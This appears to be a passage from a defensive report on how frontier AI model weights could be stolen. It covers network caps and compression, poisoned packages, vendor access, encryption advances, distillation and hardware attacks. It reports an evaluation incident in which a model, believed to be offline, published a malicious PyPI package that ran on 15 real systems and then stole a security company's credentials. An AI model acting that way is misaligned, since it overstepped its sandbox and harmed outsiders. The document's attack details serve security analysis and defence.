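Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits, which take about 4.4 hours to copy over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 200 days.

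Both figures depend on the connection's limit, so a more capable AI cannot shorten them without getting around that limit. It could look for another copy of the weights on a machine with an unrestricted connection, or for a flaw in the software that enforces the cap. This is why RAND wanted limits of this kind in hardware. Dean considers restricting fast connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching SL3. A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building.

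A slow transfer gives the developer time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this in a simple way. If the chance of detection each day is *p* and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*

The table applies this formula to the 200-day transfer and to a 12.5-day transfer, the time needed if the thief shrank the files to a sixteenth of their size.

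| Daily chance of detection | Thief finishes in 200 days | Thief finishes in 12.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 13% | 88% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 53% |

Brown and colleagues used a 0.1 percent daily chance of detecting the thief in their calculations. At that rate, a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day would still have an 82 percent chance of finishing the copy. At 5 percent a day, the same cap would stop almost every full-size copy. A cap on outgoing data therefore gives little protection unless someone is also watching the network closely.

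The formula treats detection as equally likely every day, no matter how active the thief is. Brown and colleagues admit this is a simplification, as heavier activity would be easier to spot. The formula also treats a partial copy as worthless, which seems roughly right for weights.

### Shrinking the files

Companies already compress models, usually by a factor of two to four, to make them cheaper to run. The compressed model has to work immediately, which limits how much they can compress it. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this approach could make the files.

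The main result comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. Researchers compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model with random weights and the same extra training scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed files.

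The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The exam score may also make the damage look smaller than it was. The model's score for predicting ordinary text, where lower is better, worsened from 3.28 to 3.69.

A larger model with 7 billion weights lost much more. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its exam score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, and even at 3 bits it reached only 65.5 percent. The researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the small model, so more training might have closed part of the gap. At 2.3 and 3 bits, their method did about as well as an existing method made for everyday use.

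Brown and colleagues suggest that very large models may be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more. They based this on how closely the 70 billion weights of Llama-3-70B matched the originals after compression, but they did not run the compressed model to see whether it still worked. The compressed models they did run were far smaller than a frontier model, so their experiments do not establish that a frontier model would still work after the 16-fold compression that the table's 12.5 days is based on.

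If the 2 terabytes of weights are already compressed to 4 bits each, compressing them further to 1.15 bits shrinks the files only about 3.5 times, and the transfer takes 57 days. A thief would also have to compress the weights before sending them, which means running heavy calculations on the victim's machines. Brown and colleagues leave this work out of their model and note that the developer might detect it.

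A developer setting a cap on outgoing data would still be unwise to assume that a thief will copy the files at full size. Dean defines protection against weight theft as holding off a thief for two months. For 2 terabytes of weights, that means a cap of about 33 gigabytes a day, or about 2 gigabytes a day if the thief can compress the files 16-fold.

### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the model instead of the network. The first was extra training to make the weights harder to compress. The compressed weights were only 3 to 10 percent larger as a result, which would lengthen a 12.5-day transfer to less than 14 days.

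The second defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so pieces that a thief copies on different days do not fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer of a small model. Undoing it for the whole model seemed much harder, so the defence may protect the weights better than the single-layer result suggests, but the researchers did not establish how much better.

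The researchers rated a watermark most highly. This is a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer deployed that copy. Adding one took a tenth of a second on a single processor, and the researchers could still read it without error after further training, but they did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark helps identify a stolen copy and trace which data centre it came from. It can't stop a theft, but it might deter an employee or a gang that hopes to sell the weights. It would be much less of a deterrent to a state that runs the model in secret, since the developer would presumably need the stolen files to read the watermark.

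### The servers that have to send data

A machine that only stores weights hardly needs to send any data out, so a developer can tightly cap how much it sends. The servers that answer customers also hold the weights, but they have to send data out to deliver those answers.

Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text service receives about 30 kilobytes a day. With 100 million users, the service sends out 3 terabytes a day, more than the 2-terabyte model in the example. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would support only about 330,000 users. The developer would have to split its servers into groups that each serve about that many users and have their own cap, and make sure a break-in at one group does not give access to the others.

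Pictures and sound make this harder. The researchers modelled the theft of a GPT-4-sized model, which they estimate at 3.6 terabytes, from such a service. At the upper end of their assumptions, stolen weights could make up about 0.02 percent of the outgoing data without standing out. The table is calculated from their figures and includes their most extreme case, in which the thief compresses the model 32-fold.

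| What an average user receives each day | Full-size copy | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

Adding one image a day per user makes the theft about 50 times faster, a bigger speedup than from any compression the researchers tested on a working model. Brown and colleagues propose keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce the final pictures and sound, and limiting the data that passes between them. The servers with the most valuable weights would then need to send out little more than text, however much video customers watch.

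## Compromised suppliers, broken encryption and copying through the public interface

Even a developer with a well-guarded network runs software written elsewhere, relies on encryption that other people designed, and sells its model's answers to strangers. Each of these gives a thief a way around the network's defences. AI can do much of the work, but each route also needs something AI cannot supply. The table lists RAND's 2024 scores and the main requirement that limits each route.

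| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What the attacker needs besides skilled work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code built into the developer's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | A victim that installs the poisoned version |
| Machine-learning software, data or hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | The same |
| Services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | A supplier that the developer uses |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | A vendor that holds something useful |
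| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Captured traffic, or a system that accepts a forgery |
| Deliberate backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Influence over a standard or a manufacturer |
| A secret key that undermines a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | A way into whoever holds the key |
| Recovering weights from answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | An enormous number of answers |
| Training an imitation on answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Accounts, money and chips for training |

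(Nevo and colleagues supplied the scores but not the last column.)

### Poisoned software packages

Third-party code makes up a large part of most organisations' software, and often the majority, according to RAND. Programmers download it as packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python. An attacker who gets malicious code into a popular package reaches every machine that installs the new version. The code runs with the permissions of the program that loaded it. On an engineer's laptop it can steal logins, and on a server that runs a model, the weights may be on the same machine.

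On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs send requests to many AI companies' models. Dholakia and Jaff told their users in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers got in through a security scanner called Trivy, which LiteLLM's release system ran, always accepting the newest version. A group called TeamPCP had released a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March, and it copied the token that authorises new LiteLLM releases. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to several other products.

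One victim was Mercor, a startup that supplies AI developers with training data and people to produce it. Mercor confirmed the incident (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Criminals who sell or ransom data have reason to exaggerate, so the true amount may be smaller.

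AI may have started this chain. Integrity360, a security vendor, writes that an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole the first Trivy token in late February by exploiting a badly configured workflow. This is only one vendor's account, and it does not credit AI with the later steps, so the campaign provides little evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an accident that is better evidence of what a model can do alone. In a test, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model found instructions telling the company's programmers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, so it wrote a malicious package and published it under that name. The package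 was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

The model had more trouble registering a PyPI account than programming. The account needed an email address, which in turn needed a phone number. The model could not find a free number and failed several times to get money for one, but it eventually found an email provider that did not ask for a number. A person with a spare phone would have registered in minutes, so this obstacle would not have stopped a human attacker who used AI for the rest.

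Making sure that a particular victim installs the package is much harder. None of the 15 systems belonged to the model's intended target, which did not exist. Suppose a poisoned version is available for 40 minutes. A company that fetches the newest version once a day, at a random time, has about a 3 percent chance of getting it, and one that fetches every hour has a 67 percent chance. A company that stays on one version and checks new ones before switching has almost no chance of getting it. Better AI doesn't change these odds unless it keeps the malicious code hidden for longer.

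Registries and researchers have become quicker to spot such code, at least in these cases. In 2018, according to RAND, a malicious addition to a popular JavaScript package went unnoticed for nearly two months and reached 8 million downloads. But attackers are now targeting more packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes a coordinated campaign in May 2026 that poisoned more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the package that the AI developer Mistral provides to its customers.

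Better release systems help, but not reliably. After the March attack, LiteLLM moved to a new release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Attackers still released a malicious version on 21 October. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker had to defeat several controls and that customers on the private enterprise release were not affected. It does not say whether the attacker used AI. During 2026, models improved most at tasks like getting past several controls in a row, so extra software checks probably provide less protection than they did a year earlier.

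Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have avoided all of these short-lived packages. But waiting also leaves published flaws unpatched, and GPT-5.6 Sol needed only five hours to turn a fix into a working exploit. A developer therefore has to install urgent security fixes quickly, after checking them, and let ordinary updates wait.

RAND already scored this route at 4 for a syndicate, compared with 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. The Mythos 5 incident suggests that AI could raise the two lower scores, because one model did all the technical work. But that attack hit whoever happened to install the package. A thief who wants one developer's weights still needs that developer to use the package on a machine that provides a way to reach them.

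### Vendors and contractors who hold access

Some suppliers can log in to the developer's systems or hold copies of its data, so an attacker who can use a supplier's access doesn't need to poison any code. In 2022, Lapsus$ reached 366 companies through Okta, which manages other companies' logins, after getting into Okta through one of its vendors. Hackers broke into the network of the US government's personnel office with a credential stolen from a subcontractor and got records on tens of millions of people. RAND cites both cases.

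In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, when only selected organisations were supposed to have it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and one unnamed person. Screenshots and a live demonstration also supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic's, and the group used that person's credentials.

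They also had to find the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that they guessed its location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor. If that information came from the March breach, as seems likely, the compromise of a security scanner led to breaches of LiteLLM and then Mercor, which helped the group find a frontier model that its developer considered too dangerous to release.

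The group could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the account. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary that puts frontier companies at about SL3, calls the incident a breach of Anthropic's systems, which is a stronger claim than the evidence published in April supports.

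Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group needed AI to get in. AI might have helped the group guess the location faster, but it could not have given an outsider the contractor's login. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. If each of 2,000 people has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing or losing their access, the chance that at least one does is 86 percent, compared with 2 percent for 20 people. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but he offered no evidence.

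The risk therefore depends more on what each vendor holds than on how many vendors there are. A contractor who tests a model needs only its answers. A cloud company that runs the model for customers has the weights on its machines, so a thief who breaks into the right part of that company may not need to attack the developer. RAND gave syndicates only a 2 for attacks through vendors with access. AI could raise that score where the vendor has weak digital security, because the thief would be breaking into another network, probably one less well defended than the developer's.

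### What it means to break encryption

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. Related methods let a computer prove its identity or show that a file is genuine. RAND expected that only a few capable states could attack the basic methods themselves, and it gave even the strongest states a score of only 3. It called the ability very costly and quite rare.

Most of that cost is intellectual work. A cryptographer looking for a weakness needs no accomplice and no access to the victim, but until recently very few people could do this. States kept their discoveries secret. RAND's example is differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers that became public in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it. By the cost formula, AI should ease this route more than most others.

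In September 2026, AI agents helped break the public record for factoring twice in 16 days. An RSA key, a common kind of encryption key, contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can read messages meant for the key's owner and sign files in the owner's name. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude.

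The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the calculations used machines that would otherwise have been idle. AI therefore replaced programming work, while the factoring itself still needed a great deal of hardware. With the best known method for ordinary computers, the effort to factor a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

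By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break as an 896-bit one. That fits Weis's statement that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Better programming will not make up so large a difference, though a new method might. The immediate danger is to old equipment and forgotten services that still use short keys, and AI can help a thief find such equipment and services.

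The results Anthropic published on 30 November were new mathematics from an internal Claude model that had studied lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Three of the four papers support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) explains. The fourth describes an attack on certain structured lattice problems. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

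In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The attack also needs a quantum computer, so the four papers would not help a criminal steal model weights.

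Less is known about a separate set of discoveries concerning cryptography already in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that they exist and are unrelated to the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods in response, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to a December summary on Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The two companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks.

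Outsiders can't yet tell how serious this is. A weakness in a basic algorithm would affect almost everyone and take years to remove, while one in a common piece of software might need only an update. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Secrecy delays weight thefts that would use these weaknesses, and the length of the delay depends on how soon other people have models that can find them. Secrecy also makes the findings worth stealing, and a description of an attack is too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect.

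### What the attacker still needs

An attacker who can break an encryption method still has to capture the encrypted traffic, which usually takes access to a cable or to a company that carries the data. Weights cross such cables only when the developer moves them, for instance to a new data centre.

Spies sometimes store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it years later. This works well for diplomatic secrets but less well for weights, because a frontier model may be far behind its successors by the time anyone can decrypt it. The old model would still be dangerous if some of its abilities remained harmful.

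The other use is forgery. In an operation discovered in 2012, attackers exploited weaknesses in MD5, an old method, to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, and used it to spread malicious software. Against an AI developer, a forged login token or a falsely signed update could get past a check, but the attacker would still have to reach a machine that accepts it. Stored weights are usually encrypted with a different kind of cipher, which uses the same key to lock and unlock, and neither factoring nor the lattice attack breaks that kind directly.

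Attackers rarely need to break the mathematics of encryption. In 2023, a group called Storm-0558 got hold of a Microsoft key and used it to create login tokens for the email accounts of dozens of organisations. RAND treats stolen keys as a separate route and gives it even lower scores, presumably because companies guard such keys closely. AI can help attackers break in and steal the key. It also helps them find coding errors in the software around the encryption, which is much the same work as finding other zero-days. Both approaches are more promising for a syndicate than trying to break the encryption with new mathematics.

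Deliberate backdoors depend least on skill. RAND's examples include Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher machine manufacturer that US and German intelligence secretly owned. AI could design a weak cipher, but getting customers around the world to buy one required owning a company they trusted.

### Recovering the weights from answers

Every answer a model gives depends on its weights, so in principle someone could work out the weights from enough answers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how hard this would be, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

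RAND cites work that recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models, their embedding matrices, through ordinary paid access. An embedding matrix is the table that converts between tokens and the numbers the model calculates with. It is unusually easy to infer because it sits at the edge of the model, close to the output. The layers further inside are much harder to recover. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, this table holds about 0.35 percent of the weights.

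The partial result is far from a full theft, as a rough calculation shows. If a model chooses each token from a list of 100,000, one token can reveal at most 17 bits, so a thief who wants the 16 trillion bits of a 2-terabyte model needs nearly a trillion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that costs $14 million, which is more than the budget RAND assigns to a standard state operation.

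The real number could be lower if the weights contain less information than their file size suggests, or if the service also returns the probabilities behind each answer. It is more likely to be far higher, because most tokens in a sensible answer are predictable and carry little information, and nobody has published a way to reconstruct all the weights of a frontier model from its answers. AI might help invent one, but the attacker would still have to buy the answers, and the developer would have plenty of time to notice.

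### Training an imitation

Distillation copies some of a strong model's abilities without recovering its weights. Someone collects the model's answers and trains another model, which has different weights, to produce similar ones. The technique is ordinary and mostly legitimate. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller one. Companies distil their own models, and CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that OpenAI and others offer customers tools for it. CNAS reserves the term adversarial distillation for large-scale, unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary.

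In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's capabilities through its public interface. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
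| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. DeepSeek made the fewest, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to guide a model's training. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, from which a student model can learn more than from the final answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

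These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records, in some cases to particular researchers, but it has not published the evidence. It also uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. The counts are probably accurate, because Anthropic can see its own traffic. Its claim that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on such extraction is much harder to check, since nobody has published how good their models would have been without it.

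### Why accounts, money and detection matter

AI can write the millions of varied questions that distillation needs, but it helps less with getting accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who run large networks of false accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. A model can easily sign up for accounts, but somebody has to supply the identities and payment, a limit Mythos 5 ran into when it needed a phone number.

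The cost is modest for a company. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, 16 million exchanges would cost about $480,000, compared with the $78 million estimate for training GPT-4. Long coding sessions would cost several times more. A syndicate with $1 million could also afford the answers, but it would still need a good model to start from, a large number of chips and people who know how to train models. AI can increasingly do the training work, but it cannot supply the chips. These requirements are probably why the known campaigns came from AI companies rather than gangs.

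Detection is difficult because each request looks harmless. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match. Similar prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing across accounts revealed the campaign. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns, and it now checks some kinds of account more strictly. A distiller can use AI to vary the prompts and timing, which will weaken some of these signs, but copying one narrow skill still requires asking about it very often.

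Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but by then MiniMax had collected 13 million exchanges. Other campaigns may have gone undetected. Defences around the weights don't prevent this kind of copying, because it uses answers that paying customers receive through the public interface.

An imitation picks up the skills that the distiller asked about but misses many others. It cannot easily learn from answers that the original model refuses to give, such as working exploits, whereas someone with the real weights could train the refusals away. A state that wants the most dangerous abilities of a rival's model would therefore still have reason to steal the weights.

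Companies that sell a model under their own name are also easier to punish than anonymous hackers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the US government consider sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which could cut them off from suppliers of chips and cloud computing. The threat of sanctions would do little to deter a spy agency, but a company that depends on foreign chips may decide that copying another model's answers is not worth the risk.

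## Physical entry, tampered hardware and interception

Carrying weights out on a portable drive requires someone in the room with the machines, but it avoids any cap on outgoing network data. Copying 2 terabytes to the drive at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, while sending them over a connection capped at 10 gigabytes a day takes 200 days. Other routes require control of a factory or a shipment, access to a cable, or a receiver close enough to a chip to pick up its radio signals.

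AI can help plan such operations and analyse what they collect, but it can't supply any of these things. RAND's 2024 scores mostly stay low for criminals and rise steeply for states.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What the attacker needs first | What AI can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | A person at the site | Planning, and finding flaws in electronic locks and cameras |
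| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | The device, and usually a laboratory | Analysing firmware and interpreting measurements |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Access to a cable, a room or a telephone company | Transcribing, translating and sorting |
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Someone to leave the device and someone to plug it in | Writing the code that the device runs |

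(RAND supplied the scores but not the last two columns.)

### Getting into the building

RAND cites an analysis of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, almost 12 percent of which involved some physical element, though the analysts may have defined "physical" differently from RAND. In an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds, attackers posed as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed devices that recorded what staff typed. Attackers can use any job that gives access to the right room, including air conditioning repair.

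AI can research a building and its staff, invent a cover story and produce convincing paperwork. It can also help an intruder get past locks and cameras, because most of these are now computers. Researchers at the security company F-Secure found a flaw in one hotel lock system that let them make master keys, and activists broke into more than 100,000 security cameras made by Verkada.

Finding such flaws is much like finding other zero-days. RAND gave criminal syndicates a 4 for finding zero-days but a 1 for evading physical access controls, so the lower score probably reflects the difficulty of sending someone in more than the difficulty of the hacking. AI will make it easier to break into sites that rely mainly on electronic locks, but it will help much less in getting past a guard who knows the staff by sight.

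Breaking in doesn't require a trained agent. RAND warns that where a building is easy to enter, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals with almost no risk of being caught. A hired burglar would struggle in a well-guarded data centre, and might not know which of thousands of machines to look for. AI could help the burglar identify the right ones.

Some attackers use force. In the fourth break-in at a Chicago data facility in two years, robbers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. A state willing to do this hardly needs AI, and a language model can't supply armed people to a gang that lacks them.

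States can also reach devices outside the building. Border officers can demand an employee's phone, and intelligence services can get into hotel rooms. US border officers detained an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on his return from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his work phone. Such a device probably doesn't hold weights, but it may hold logins and messages, and AI can search a copied phone much faster than a person can.

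### Planted devices

RAND gave syndicates and the strongest states the same score, 4, for planting portable devices. A thief can leave a rigged USB stick in a car park and wait for an employee to carry it past the guards. In 2008, malicious software from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East infected US Defense Department networks, which led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

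The equipment is cheap. RAND found an $80 USB drive that types commands into a computer and a $180 charging cable with a hidden remote-control chip. Spending more improves the odds of success only a little, because they depend mainly on whether somebody plugs the device in and whether the computer accepts it.

AI could help an amateur write the code for such a device, which might raise the amateur's score of 2. The gain is probably small, because the $180 cable comes with much of the skilled work already done. A developer can also block most of these devices, however good their code, by setting its computers to refuse any device it has not approved.

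### Protected processors

Encrypting the weight files does not fully protect them while a model is running, because the processors need the decrypted weights. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, and the software reads them in a predictable order, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out. Someone with access to the server could attach a device that intercepts data passing between its chips.

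Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that even the machine's administrators don't have. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. A developer could then release the key to its weights only to machines with a valid attestation. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the protection covers weights in GPU memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the measures it considers, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

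In 2025, two groups of researchers defeated these protections with cheap equipment. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The hardware for one attack, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

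Both attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used these repeats to recover a secret key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could sign false attestations for software running without any protection.

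The attack also affects Nvidia's system, which builds on the processor's protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's system inherits those protections' assumptions about attackers. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI software outside the protected area while passing the check.

Intel told the researchers that an update could not fix the encryption in current processors, and Intel (2025) repeated that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies expect data centre operators to keep attackers away from the machines.

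### How close this comes to a frontier data centre

A thief using an interposer on a developer's own server has to open the machine and control its operating system. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that the likely attackers were rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, police and people who handle memory modules during manufacture or shipping. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. Data centre GPUs keep their memory in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer, so this equipment wouldn't read the weights directly from GPU memory.

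A false attestation may be the more serious danger, because the thief can prepare it without entering the data centre. Someone could buy a genuine server, extract its key at home and use it to request the key to the weights from a developer's system. This could work if the system trusts any genuine Intel processor, but not if it accepts only processors on a list of the developer's own machines, as Chuang and colleagues recommend. A developer who lets other companies run its model on their premises would need to be especially careful about which machines it trusts.

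AI is most likely to help by finding ways to do the same thing in software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips that needs no interposer. The researchers found a flaw in the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and used it to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key.

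People found those flaws, and the paper's account of the attack doesn't credit AI. But finding them takes the kind of reverse engineering that AI now does well. Locks and guards don't stop a physical attack once someone has found a way to carry it out in software. Some routes are therefore likely to move out of this group, particularly those that depend on firmware.

Older ways of opening protected hardware remain difficult. They include freezing memory chips to preserve the data in them, disturbing a chip's power supply and firing a laser at its transistors. RAND thought probably only large organisations that regularly attack hardware would develop the expertise. It gave standard state operations a 2 and the strongest states only a 3. Cheap interposers don't by themselves raise the amateur's score of 1, because the scores also depend on whether the attacker can reach the device.

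### Equipment altered before delivery

An attacker who can't enter a data centre may be able to tamper with equipment on its way there. In a 2010 document leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA described intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing hidden devices and sending the packages on to the buyers. The NSA needed to know who had ordered what and to have access to the parcels. AI could help pick out a useful shipment from millions of records, but only for an attacker who already has the records and can intercept the delivery.

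RAND does not separately score tampering with a server in transit. Such tampering falls under attacks on services and equipment, for which a criminal syndicate scored 4. That category also includes ordinary hacking of software suppliers, so the score is weak evidence of whether a syndicate could alter a server in transit.

Operations of this kind can be very large. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the planners of Stuxnet set up several front companies to get one mechanic into Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, and attacked five suppliers beforehand. AI could write the front companies' websites and letters in an afternoon, but it couldn't find a mechanic willing to carry the software inside.

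A chip's designer or manufacturer could go further and build in a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that works against the chip's owner. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues built a prototype for small wireless devices that run AI models (*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, 2025). The Trojan hides one byte of the weights in tiny changes to the start of each Wi-Fi transmission. Ordinary receivers are unaffected, while a specially built receiver within range collects the bytes. The Trojan made the transmitter's circuitry only about 1 percent larger.

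The channel carries about 3,100 bytes per second. The largest model that Barbaza and colleagues tried was 22 megabytes, and sending one copy took just under two hours. At the same speed, a 2-terabyte model would take about 20 years. With a poor signal, the receiver would need nine copies to correct the errors. The prototype had no AI processor, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. Servers in a data centre also normally use cables rather than Wi-Fi.

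The same channel could send a 32-byte encryption key in about a hundredth of a second. Earlier researchers designed such Trojans mainly to leak keys, and key theft is also the more plausible threat to a frontier developer, though the thief would also need a copy of the encrypted weights. In both cases the attacker must control the design or the factory, or pay someone who does, and a better AI model doesn't give the attacker that control or a person to bribe.

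AI helps attackers more with finding flaws in legitimate hardware than with tampering. RAND cites a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte that revealed firmware flaws affecting millions of servers in data centres. An attacker who can find such a flaw doesn't need to touch a shipment. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls on the US government to map AI hardware supply chains, including shipping routes, to find where someone could tamper with the hardware.

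### Cables and conversations

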